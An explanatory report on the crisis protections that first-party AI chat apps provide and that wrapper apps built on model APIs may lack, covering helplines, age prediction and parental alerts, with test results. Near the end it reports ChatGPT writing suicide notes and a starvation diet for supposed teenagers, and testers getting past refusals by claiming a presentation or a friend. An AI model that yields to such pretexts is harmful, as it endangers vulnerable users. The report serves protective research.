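# Missing protections in apps built on AI model APIs: crisis features, monitoring and who is responsible

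## What a model API delivers and what a wrapper app adds

A chat app such as ChatGPT or Claude combines a large language model, which generates text in response to text, with a lot of ordinary software. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are *model providers*. They usually sell access to their models both through a *first-party app* for the public and through a *model API* (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets outside software send text to the model and receive its reply. The person or company using that connection is the *developer*, and an app that gets its replies through it is a *wrapper app*. A wrapper app is *thin* when the developer has added little beyond an interface and a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the app sends to the model with the user's messages.

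*Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than a million people talking to ChatGPT about suicide each week. Providers have added features to their own apps that look for signs of distress and point the user towards help. A developer who uses the same model through the API usually has to build those features, so the question is how far thin apps leave distressed users and minors without them. Apps that run on downloaded open-weight models fall outside this question because no provider handles their traffic.

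### Three layers

A chat product has three layers. The *model* is the trained network, and its training shapes what it writes. For example, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, according to the company's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The *surrounding software* includes classifiers (smaller models that score text for signs such as suicidal intent), rules that route a conversation to a different model, account records and logs. The *interface* is everything on the screen, from the text box to the settings menu.

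Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, uses all three. The model writes the reply. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* explains that a classifier also scans the active conversation for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios about suicide. When it flags something, a banner directs the user to a trained professional, a helpline or resources for their country. A developer who buys Claude through the API gets the model that writes the reply. Anthropic describes the classifier and the banner as features of Claude.ai.

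An API provider may supply safety filters along with the model, as Microsoft does when it sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* divides protections into four levels: the model, a "safety system" of platform filters, the application, and "positioning", meaning what users learn about the product's limits. Microsoft assigns the system prompt and the user experience to the application developer. It suggests that developers consider measures such as a prewritten response for the app to show when it detects a harmful query, which is close to what a crisis banner does.

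### What a chat request contains

The simplest request in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* contains the name of the model, a limit on the length of the reply, and a list of messages, each labeled "user" or "assistant". The developer can add a system prompt in a separate field. The API returns the generated text, a code for why generation stopped, and a count of tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure and bill text. The example request has no field for the name, age or location of the person typing.

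This API is stateless by default, so Anthropic's servers treat each request as a new one. To continue a conversation, the developer's software resends all the earlier messages, including the model's replies, with the user's next message. In Anthropic's examples, a bare greeting is 12 input tokens, while a follow-up question sent with the greeting and the first reply is 30. A conversation that has run all evening produces a very long request unless the developer's software trims it. Developers have a financial reason to trim because they pay for the resent text, but dropping the oldest messages may also remove whatever the user disclosed in them.

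Developers can also write the model's side of the conversation history. Anthropic's documentation allows earlier "assistant" messages that Claude never generated. The provider receives the transcript that the developer's software assembled, and can compare it with the original exchanges only if it stored them.

The provider also may not know that two requests concern the same person. The API key, a secret code sent with each request, identifies the developer's account rather than the app's user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes attaching a stable identifier for each end user, scrambled to hide their email address, as "recommended but not required".

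Providers now offer to keep the history themselves, a shift that VentureBeat traces to OpenAI's release of its Responses API in March 2025. OpenAI still describes each text-generation request as independent, but a developer can link requests by passing along the identifier of the previous response. Google's *Interactions API* works similarly and stores conversations by default. For OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, OpenAI's *Migrate to Responses* leaves the conversation history to the developer. The storage terms differ a good deal:

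| API | Default arrangement | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Messages | Developer resends the full history | "Message threads", in beta, hold the history; a thread expires 5 minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use |
| OpenAI Responses | OpenAI saves each response for 30 days | Developer can switch storage off, or use a "conversation" object with no 30-day limit |
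| Google Interactions | Google stores each exchange for 55 days on the paid tier and 1 day on the free tier | Developer can switch storage off and resend the history |

Storage of this kind gives the provider a longer record that it could examine. It does not show who is typing, because the identifier belongs to a conversation and the developer's software decides whose messages go into it. Google's stored history leaves out the system prompt, so the developer must send it again with every request. If a developer's only guidance on suicidal users is in the system prompt and the software sends it only once, the guidance no longer applies from the second message on.

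### One message through two apps

Suppose a sixteen-year-old types, late in the evening, that she can see no reason to go on.

If she is using ChatGPT, the message goes directly to OpenAI, which also holds the earlier conversation and her account, including the date of birth she gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that also estimates age from signals such as the general topics a person discusses and the times of day they use the app. The system can move her account into a teen version even if her stated date of birth makes her an adult. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* adds usage patterns over time to the list of signals. These signals exist only because one company sees the same account for weeks or months. If OpenAI's automated monitoring detects a serious risk, OpenAI can show a helpline message on her screen and alert a parent who has linked accounts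 with her. If an adult has named a "trusted contact" in the settings, trained OpenAI staff review the situation before OpenAI notifies that person.

If she is using a wrapper app, her message typically goes first to the developer's server. The developer's software retrieves the earlier messages, adds the system prompt and sends everything to the provider using the developer's API key. The provider's model generates a reply, and filters may run before or after the model. The reply returns to the developer's server, and the app displays it. The provider never controls the screen, and the basic request does not include her date of birth or a way to reach her parents. The developer may have that information or may have asked only for an email address.

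| | First-party app | Wrapper app |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the message | Provider | Developer, then provider |
| Conversation history | Provider | Developer; provider too, if the developer resends it or uses stored conversations |
| Identity and age | Provider, through the account | Developer, if the app asks; provider sees at most an optional code |
| Power to show a banner | Provider | Developer |
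| Power to alert a relative | Provider, if the user or a parent has set this up | Developer, if the app collects a contact |

The provider still has some influence over what she reads. A model trained to mention a helpline can do so in its reply in any app. Anthropic's API also reports when the model has refused a request and which policy category the refusal fell under, and the developer can choose whether to have the app show its own message in response.

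A data leak at Chat & Ask AI, a large wrapper app, showed that the app stored its users' conversations. The app let users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that a misconfigured database had exposed users' complete chat histories, with timestamps and the name each user had given the chatbot. An independent security researcher told the outlet that he could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and that he had analysed a sample of a million messages. The exposed chats included questions about painless suicide and requests for suicide notes. The totals rest on the researcher's account alone. According to Fox News, the large companies operate the models and the app handles the storage. The app's developer, the Turkish company Codeway, therefore held the long-term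 record that session monitoring (automated assessment of whole conversations for signs of risk) would need. The reporting does not establish whether Codeway ever used it for that purpose.

### Kinds of third-party app

Thin wrappers like Chat & Ask AI are general-purpose chat apps and close substitutes for ChatGPT. They seem to be common. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025), a study of Android apps with language-model components, found that most of the apps in its dataset were mainly chatbots. The median app had 8 "stars", a popularity count used on public code repositories, while the most popular had 58,129. The dataset may not represent commercial app stores, but it suggests that many of these apps are tiny projects, which are unlikely to employ anyone to review conversations.

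Other products differ in ways that matter for a user in distress.

*Companion apps* offer a persistent character for friendship or romance. Replika is a well-known example, although a companion app is a wrapper only if its replies come through a provider's API. Because the relationship is long, the developer has far more conversation history than a single chat would provide, and users have more reason to confide.

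*Specialised mental-health apps* come in clinical and non-clinical forms. Cooper and colleagues explain that in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical systems strictly, as medical devices, while the Federal Trade Commission oversees non-clinical well-being tools relatively lightly, as consumer technology. Companies intend the non-clinical tools for people without diagnosed illnesses or suicidal thoughts, but have no sure way of keeping other people out. The closure of Woebot suggests that companies have an incentive to avoid seeking FDA approval. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that used a rule-based system to deliver personalised exercises, operated in over 120 countries and closed while seeking that approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute the closure partly to the agency's uncertainty about how to regulate such a product and partly to competition from language-model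 tools that never sought approval.

*School tools* have a school between the developer and the pupil. The school generally knows who its pupils are and how old they are, and has adults who can act on a warning. It may also want to set its own thresholds. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* describes a filter that scores harmful content by severity, so that each organisation can decide what to block and what only to flag.

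*Toys with chatbots* let the user talk to the model through a microphone and a loudspeaker. The user may be too young to read. If the toy has no screen, it can't show a banner, so any protection has to come through speech or an app on a parent's phone.

Finally, an *individual using the API directly*, with a personal key and a short script, is both developer and user. The provider knows who the account holder is, but there is no separate developer to add protections, and few people will build a crisis feature for themselves.

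### Why providers leave safety to developers

Providers' technical documentation contains more recommendations than reasons, so the case for delegating is partly an inference from what they ask developers to do.

The protections an app needs depend largely on its use. The same API serves programming assistants, contract search, fiction writing and customer support, and a helpline banner that suits a lonely teenager would intrude on a novelist, or on crisis charity staff drafting training material. Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* accordingly treats the model and the safety system as platform layers, with protections common to many applications, and separates them from the system prompt and the user experience. Microsoft's overview gives the example of an inaccurate summary of a doctor's notes, which is riskier than an inaccurate summary of an online article,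 though the model may be the same.

Developers are also closer to their users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers require users to register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. It also suggests using a free moderation tool or building a filter tailored to the app's use. For apps that serve minors, OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* makes the developer "solely responsible" for lawful use.

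Business customers such as hospitals and law firms also have good reason to object if the provider studies their clients' conversations or contacts those clients directly. Customers can therefore switch storage off, and OpenAI commits not to train its models on API data without explicit consent. These privacy protections can make monitoring harder. OpenAI tells developers not to process personal data of children under 13 unless they have first arranged for the company to retain none of it. This protects the children's records, but it also leaves OpenAI with no stored history in which to notice that a child is deteriorating.

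These arguments are persuasive for a hospital or a school, which has staff, knows its users and can set sensible rules. They are much weaker for a thin consumer wrapper. Its developer holds the conversation history and controls what appears on screen, but may not know a user's age and may have nobody to read an alert. OpenAI, by contrast, drew on a network of more than 260 physicians when it designed its trusted-contact feature. API customers' uses vary too much to force one banner on all of them, but that is a poor reason to withhold a ready-made crisis feature from developers of general chat apps, whose product closely resembles the provider's own.

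## What first-party apps do when a user seems at risk

OpenAI has built most of ChatGPT's crisis features since August 2025. A *crisis feature* is anything a product does beyond the model's words when a user seems at risk, such as showing a helpline or alerting a parent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, listed ChatGPT's existing safeguards and the company's plans for more.

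### Detecting distress

Most crisis features start when software flags a user as possibly in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the billion-plus weekly users that OpenAI claimed for ChatGPT by September 2026 would include about 1.5 million such people.

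Because so few users are at risk, false alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 are at risk, and the classifier flags 135 of them along with about 1,000 people who are fine, so nearly nine in ten flags are mistakes. Those error rates are only illustrative, but OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off and accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations. A mistaken helpline message does little harm, but a mistaken text to a parent can do real harm, which is a good reason to have a person check before it is sent.

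By August 2025 OpenAI was also running classifiers on ChatGPT's replies and blocking those that went against the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and people who had not logged in. OpenAI conceded that some replies that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

ChatGPT's protections also worked less well in long conversations. It might give a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, then many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

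Danger can also build up across separate chats. A user might describe despair on Monday, then open a new chat on Thursday with an ordinary-sounding question about a medicine. OpenAI developed "safety summaries" for such cases and announced them in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The feature therefore needs a record that connects one person's conversations.

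OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI ran these tests itself on deliberately hard cases and published the gains without the underlying rates, so the results do not show how often ChatGPT still fails.

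### Switching to a more careful model

*Sensitive-conversation routing* means passing a conversation that shows signs of distress to a different model or mode. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon route some of these conversations to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Signs such as acute distress would trigger the switch, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

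OpenAI was testing the system by the end of that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that routing worked message by message, that the switch to another model was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 3 October 2025 made GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, as good as the reasoning model at responding to users in distress, and OpenAI began routing distressed users of its non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, so any routing today must lead to another model.

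Routing a distressed user to another model requires access to the conversation's text and control over which model answers. A wrapper app can do something similar only if its developer writes software to detect distress and switch models.

### Helplines and break reminders

ChatGPT can point a user to a helpline in two ways. The first is through the model's reply. OpenAI trains the model to refer users to 988 (the suicide and crisis line) in the US, Samaritans in the UK, and an international directory elsewhere.

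The other is a small message in the interface, such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the message appears when OpenAI's systems detect content that may relate to mental or emotional distress, in what the user types or on web pages viewed in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's browser. The user can click once to reach local services, which OpenAI chooses based on the user's location and gets through a partner called ThroughLine. OpenAI gives no launch date for the message, but ChatGPT already had localised helplines when OpenAI launched trusted contacts on 7 May 2026.

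Claude.ai's crisis banner also needs the text of the current chat and control of the screen, but no record of earlier chats.

ChatGPT's break reminders depend on how long a session lasts rather than on signs of distress. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reported their launch on 4 August 2025. OpenAI did not publish a threshold and said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear. A wrapper's developer could build a similar reminder with little more than a timer.

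### Estimating age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. When the system moves an account into the teen experience, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, sexual or violent role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information.

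If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, they get an email and a prompt, and can prove their age with a selfie or identity document through Persona, an outside verification company. Teenagers mistaken for adults get no such prompt and have little reason to correct the error.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI added a teen version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). ChatGPT switches it on for users who give an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that it covered free and paid personal plans worldwide, with full availability in Australia expected on 8 September. The launch also brought study tools, reminders before some image uploads and stricter rules for the model, which is not supposed to use romantic language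 with teenagers or imply that it has feelings.

ChatGPT for Teens consists of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features added to ChatGPT, and is not a separate model that OpenAI could sell to developers.

### Alerting a parent or a trusted contact

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. Alerting a parent involves several steps, which OpenAI describes in its launch post, *家長控制簡介* (2025) ("Introducing Parental Controls"), and its current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

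1. A parent or a teenager sends an invitation, and the other accepts it. Safety alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, but may take "up to a few hours" to become active.
2. OpenAI's software detects a possible risk in the teenager's conversations.
3. Specially trained reviewers look at the case. They have to identify a serious self-harm concern, or behaviour that may indicate disordered eating and could signal a health concern.
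4. OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert names the type of concern and may include support resources, but it contains none of the conversation.

OpenAI has expanded the triggers since launch. On 13 July 2026 it added alerts for when it bans a linked teenager's account over violent activity, which may involve a different kind of review. It announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August 2026 and launched them on 10 September.

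Parents get alerts only if their account is linked to their teenager's, and either of them can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager unlinks them, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop. OpenAI also warns parents on its help page that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature for adults on 7 May 2026. The contact must accept the invitation within a week. If OpenAI's monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A human then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour.

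When a user seems to be planning to harm someone else, human reviewers can ban the account and, if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, may refer the case to the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. A month later it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

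Human review needs paid staff, which is the part that the developer of a small wrapper app would find hardest to copy.

### How well the features worked in tests

Common Sense Media, an American children's media charity, published the most detailed outside test of these features, *ChatGPT for Teens*, in October 2026. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

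#### Parental alerts

In one experiment, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no chat history, and linked each to a parent account before chatting. They played four characters, including a 14-year-old asking for help planning her suicide and a 16-year-old describing a year of purging. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every one contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

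Testers did receive four alerts in the charity's wider set of mental-health tests, which ran for weeks. Before the launch, they sent 990 prompts from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these prompts called for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers used another such account to send 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a resource. Two alerts arrived again, both within an hour of testing on the relevant topics.

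A parent needs one timely warning, not hundreds, so counting this as two successes in 541 attempts would be a mistake. A three-day delay is still a serious failure, and neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation that triggered it.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an accumulated history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a disclosure is. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, OpenAI instead said that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It had told the charity that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it updated a help article to mention the requirement. The charity found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others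 for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

OpenAI's objection considerably weakens the experiment with new accounts. If a test conversation ended within three hours of linking, the missing alert is little evidence of whether OpenAI can detect a crisis. Only the accounts linked for longer are informative, and the charity does not say how many there were. The accounts that did produce alerts had been linked for longer, had more history and were paid rather than free, so the test cannot show which of these differences mattered. The charity also did not test an account with months of homework questions followed by one explicit disclosure, which would have settled the question.

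The objection does not explain the three-day delay on an account that testers used for weeks. Whatever the cause, a parent who links accounts because they are already worried may get no warning that night.

Mental-health apps made specifically for teenagers can alert parents faster. In the charity's evaluations of these apps, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Some specialised third-party apps may therefore protect a teenager better than ChatGPT does, but a general-purpose app that adds little to the underlying model has no comparable service.

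#### Crisis referrals

For the referral test, three psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts and marked 201 as calling for a crisis resource. Testers sent the same prompts from linked 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch and scored each response. The test does not depend on when anyone linked an account.

| What the response did, across the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
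|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed 26% of the warranted referrals after the launch, up from 23% before it. In both periods, 88% of responses about suicide and self-harm offered some resource. The share of responses that included a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts thought none of these prompts needed one.

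The replies were better than these figures suggest. Clinical reviewers found much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in the tests. For instance, it refused to help a 13-year-old hide an eating disorder from her mother. But after the launch, it nearly stopped asking questions that could establish whether the user was in immediate danger. Virtually all responses to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, compared with 13% afterwards.

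Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two test periods, so the teen version may not have caused the decline. It also did not measure how often its raters agreed with each other, and clinicians often disagree about such replies. In OpenAI's research of October 2025, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. Disagreement between raters could easily explain the small fall from 77% to 74%. The overall failure rate of about a quarter is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both periods.

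#### Age prediction and the interface

Testers also tried to trigger age prediction on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, mentioning middle school, puberty and locker combinations, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but no account moved to the teen version. A week is a short record for a system that relies partly on how long an account has existed and its usage over time. Still, the result fits poorly with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer experience when it is unsure.

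Testers saw only two ChatGPT break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts split across several chats, which suggests that the reminders depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time a person spends in the app. A teenager who regularly opens new chats might never see one.

The interface also sometimes interrupted these conversations. In one where the tester described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT asked which of two responses they preferred, to help OpenAI test a new version. It asked for an App Store rating an hour into another conversation, about disordered eating. A simple app built on the API, without such prompts, would at least have avoided these interruptions.

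#### The tester's interests

The Los Angeles Times reports that the institute gets part of its funding from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI checked a draft for factual accuracy but had no control over the findings. Common Sense Media had also advised OpenAI on parental controls in 2025, when one of its directors called them "a good starting point", and it later sponsored Adam's Law, a California chatbot law that OpenAI endorsed. The charity therefore has a reason to judge OpenAI leniently because of the funding, and a reason to find failures because it campaigned for the law. The results could still be right or wrong, and OpenAI could help readers check them by publishing how many alerts it sends, how long they take and how many cases its reviewers reject.

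### What does not travel with the model's reply

On this evidence, people who use wrapper apps miss protections that work unevenly even in ChatGPT. The loss is clearest for features that families don't have to set up, such as the local helpline message. It is less certain for parental alerts, because many ChatGPT users would not have switched them on and the alerts might not arrive in time.

The table shows what each feature needs besides a model that can write a reply. "Account" means knowing who the user is or how old they are. "History" means earlier messages or chats, and "interface" means control of the screen or another way to reach someone. A "yes" marks something a developer must supply for the feature to work in another app.

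| Feature | Account | History | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline named in the model's reply | No | No | No |
| Automatic blocking of unsafe replies | No, though stricter for known minors | No | No |
| Routing to another model | No | Yes, the current chat | No, but needs control of model choice |
| ChatGPT's local helpline message | No, but needs a location | No | Yes |
| Claude.ai's crisis banner | No, but needs a country | Yes, the current chat | Yes |
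| Break reminder | No | Yes, the length of the chat | Yes |
| Safety summaries | Yes | Yes, across chats | No |
| Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens | Yes | Yes, use over time | Yes |
| Alert to a parent | Yes, two linked accounts | Yes | Yes, plus human reviewers |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Yes, and the contact's consent | Yes | Yes, plus human reviewers |

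## How the same model responds through the API

A wrapper app keeps any protections the provider has trained into the model. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what text it generates. If ChatGPT and a wrapper app use the same version of a model, they share the weights that make it refuse to describe a suicide method, reply sympathetically to someone in despair and suggest calling a hotline. OpenAI describes its hotline referrals as "built into model behavior", so a distressed user should get one even if the app's developer never considered suicide risk.

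The referral may be less useful through the API, though. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes a sample reply to a suicidal user. The reply gives the American number, 988, and advises anyone outside the United States to check with local health services. A teenager in Lisbon might get a number she can't use, unless the developer has put her country in the system prompt.

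### What a developer may change

The Model Spec covers the API as well as ChatGPT. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Root rules rank highest. They come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come next. Only OpenAI can set them, and they may vary with the product or the user's age. Developers' instructions rank third, followed by users' instructions and then guidelines, which are weak defaults that context alone can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the result as a fairly small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults.

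In the edition of 27 October 2025, the guidance that matters most to a distressed user is spread over several levels:

| Guidance to the model | Level | Can a developer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage or enable self-harm | Root | No |
| Tell the user that they are not alone and that help exists; urge immediate help if they are in imminent danger | Root | No |
| Do not affirm ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress | Root | No |
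| Acknowledge feelings, suggest further support where appropriate, offer crisis resources | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Do not diagnose, recommend specific treatments or end the conversation | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| On medical questions, inform without giving definitive advice, and add a short disclaimer | Developer | Yes, with an explicit instruction |

The root rule on self-harm also covers danger that the user only implies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should express concern and suggest a crisis line. Telling the user that hardware stores sell rope counts as a violation.

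Suppose a homework app's system prompt tells the model to answer maths questions and decline everything else. A pupil who writes that she feels lonely might get a polite refusal, because supportive conversation is a default that the developer has switched off. If she writes that she is going to kill herself tonight, the root rule should override the system prompt and the reply should urge her to get help at once. Cases in between are harder, such as a pupil mentioning in passing that she used to cut herself. The reply would depend on whether the model treats this as a credible risk, and a thin app may have no other safeguard if the model gets it wrong.

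OpenAI also makes some commitments only for its own consumer products. In ChatGPT, it promises to give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and to stop personalisation from overriding anything above the guideline level. It encourages API developers to follow the same principles but, within its usage policies, doesn't require them to. Part of OpenAI's reasoning is that users can always turn to its own products, but this doesn't help much if they don't know that the app they are using works differently.

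Guidance for teenagers has a similar limit. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* presents the company's principles for users aged 13 to 17 as a guide to how ChatGPT should treat them. In an app built on the API, the model can judge a user's age only from the conversation unless the developer provides it.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation and care, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger thezvi compared it with the previous text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles. OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when explaining the purpose of root rules, which thezvi considers a bad change, although most of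 the key elements remain. The previous edition, dated 18 August, added clarifications about teenagers, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

Anthropic's equivalent is a "constitution" for Claude, which relies more on character and judgement than on ranked rules. Under the version published in January 2026, developers can restrict what Claude helps with, but when a life is at risk, Claude should still point users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the developer instructs. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided nothing in the conversation indicates a risk.

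These documents describe what the companies intend. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the latest edition. Testing is therefore needed to show how far a wrapper app's users can rely on the root rules.

### When there is no system prompt

Some thin apps may send the provider only the user's words. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI tells its models that, for API traffic in general, they cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer. OpenAI does not tell them to assume that a professional is typing, or that a vulnerable person is. The root rules apply in either case.

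Anthropic's constitution goes further towards treating this traffic as developers' own. If there is no system prompt, Claude should infer that it is probably being accessed through the API and act as a good general collaborator for that audience. That guess is sensible when a programmer is trying out the model, but poor when the developer of a chat app has left the system prompt empty, because a sixteen-year-old's message in that app can look exactly like a programmer's test. Claude must still mention emergency services if she says her life is in danger. She is less protected if she asks an ambiguous question, such as the maximum dose of a medicine, which the model might answer more frankly for a developer than for a teenager.

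### Tests of models outside their apps

Researchers often test named models without the consumer app around them. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) selected 2,252 user messages from a pool of more than 239,000, taken from 12 public mental-health datasets. The selection covered six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and substance abuse, as well as messages that showed no crisis. They used 206 messages to check their methods and the other 2,046 for the test.

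Five models answered each test message three times, giving about 30,700 replies. A language model then scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria psychologists had designed. The researchers had first compared its scores with those of human experts on a smaller set.

Several models responded fairly reliably when a user disclosed a crisis outright. They did worse with indirect hints, often used stock phrases and missed the user's context. Harmful replies were very rare from gpt-5-nano and deepseek-v3.2-exp but much more common from gpt-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and grok-4-fast. OpenAI made both gpt-5-nano and gpt-4o-mini, so two wrapper apps that buy from the same provider can expose their users to quite different risks.

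The difference between an LLM and a chatbot matters a good deal for a user in distress, because ChatGPT adds software that a test of a bare model leaves out. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, saying in a footnote that the distinction does not matter for their research. Their results are a better guide to a thin wrapper app than to ChatGPT, and they cover only the first reply, because the test used single messages.

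*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still respond safely in longer conversations when a user's distress is tied to a delusion, such as the belief that self-harm serves a spiritual purpose. The researchers based 30 fictional users on 40 real case reports, and another language model wrote the users' messages. Each conversation had 16 turns and moved from casual chat through mild and moderate distress to four turns involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an intention to hurt others. Every fictional user appeared in two versions, one with a delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion. In all, the researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

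With a minimal system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each endorsed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of turns, and three smaller open-weight models did so in 53% to 61%. Without the delusion, every model stayed below 6%. The weaker models could still detect distress when the user was delusional, but they were much less likely to direct the user to help. By the study's measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 never enabled harm under the minimal prompt.

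This is good news for wrapper apps built on those two models, because the researchers tested them without the providers' apps or the slower reasoning modes. It is weaker evidence about conversations that run for hundreds of messages, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. The scores also came from a language model, though its agreement with human annotators on the three safety measures was fairly high, between 0.72 and 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

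### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests

In 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a watchdog group, posed as vulnerable teenagers and interacted with ChatGPT for more than three hours, according to TRT World. They then repeated their requests and classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous.

ChatGPT usually warned the supposed teenagers against risky behaviour, and often gave them a crisis hotline. It also produced a very low-calorie diet for a 13-year-old girl who was unhappy with her appearance, and suicide notes addressed to another girl's parents, siblings and friends. When it refused, researchers could often get the answer by saying they needed it for a presentation or for a friend. It volunteered further information nearly half the time.

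The researchers set up at least one account for a fake 13-year-old, so that part of the work took place in the app. His date of birth did not appear to affect ChatGPT's response when he asked how to get drunk. TRT World does not say whether the 1,200 responses also came from the app or from the API, the usual route for collecting replies in bulk. If they came through the API, they would reflect the model and whatever prompt CCDH sent with each request, without an account, an age or an interface.

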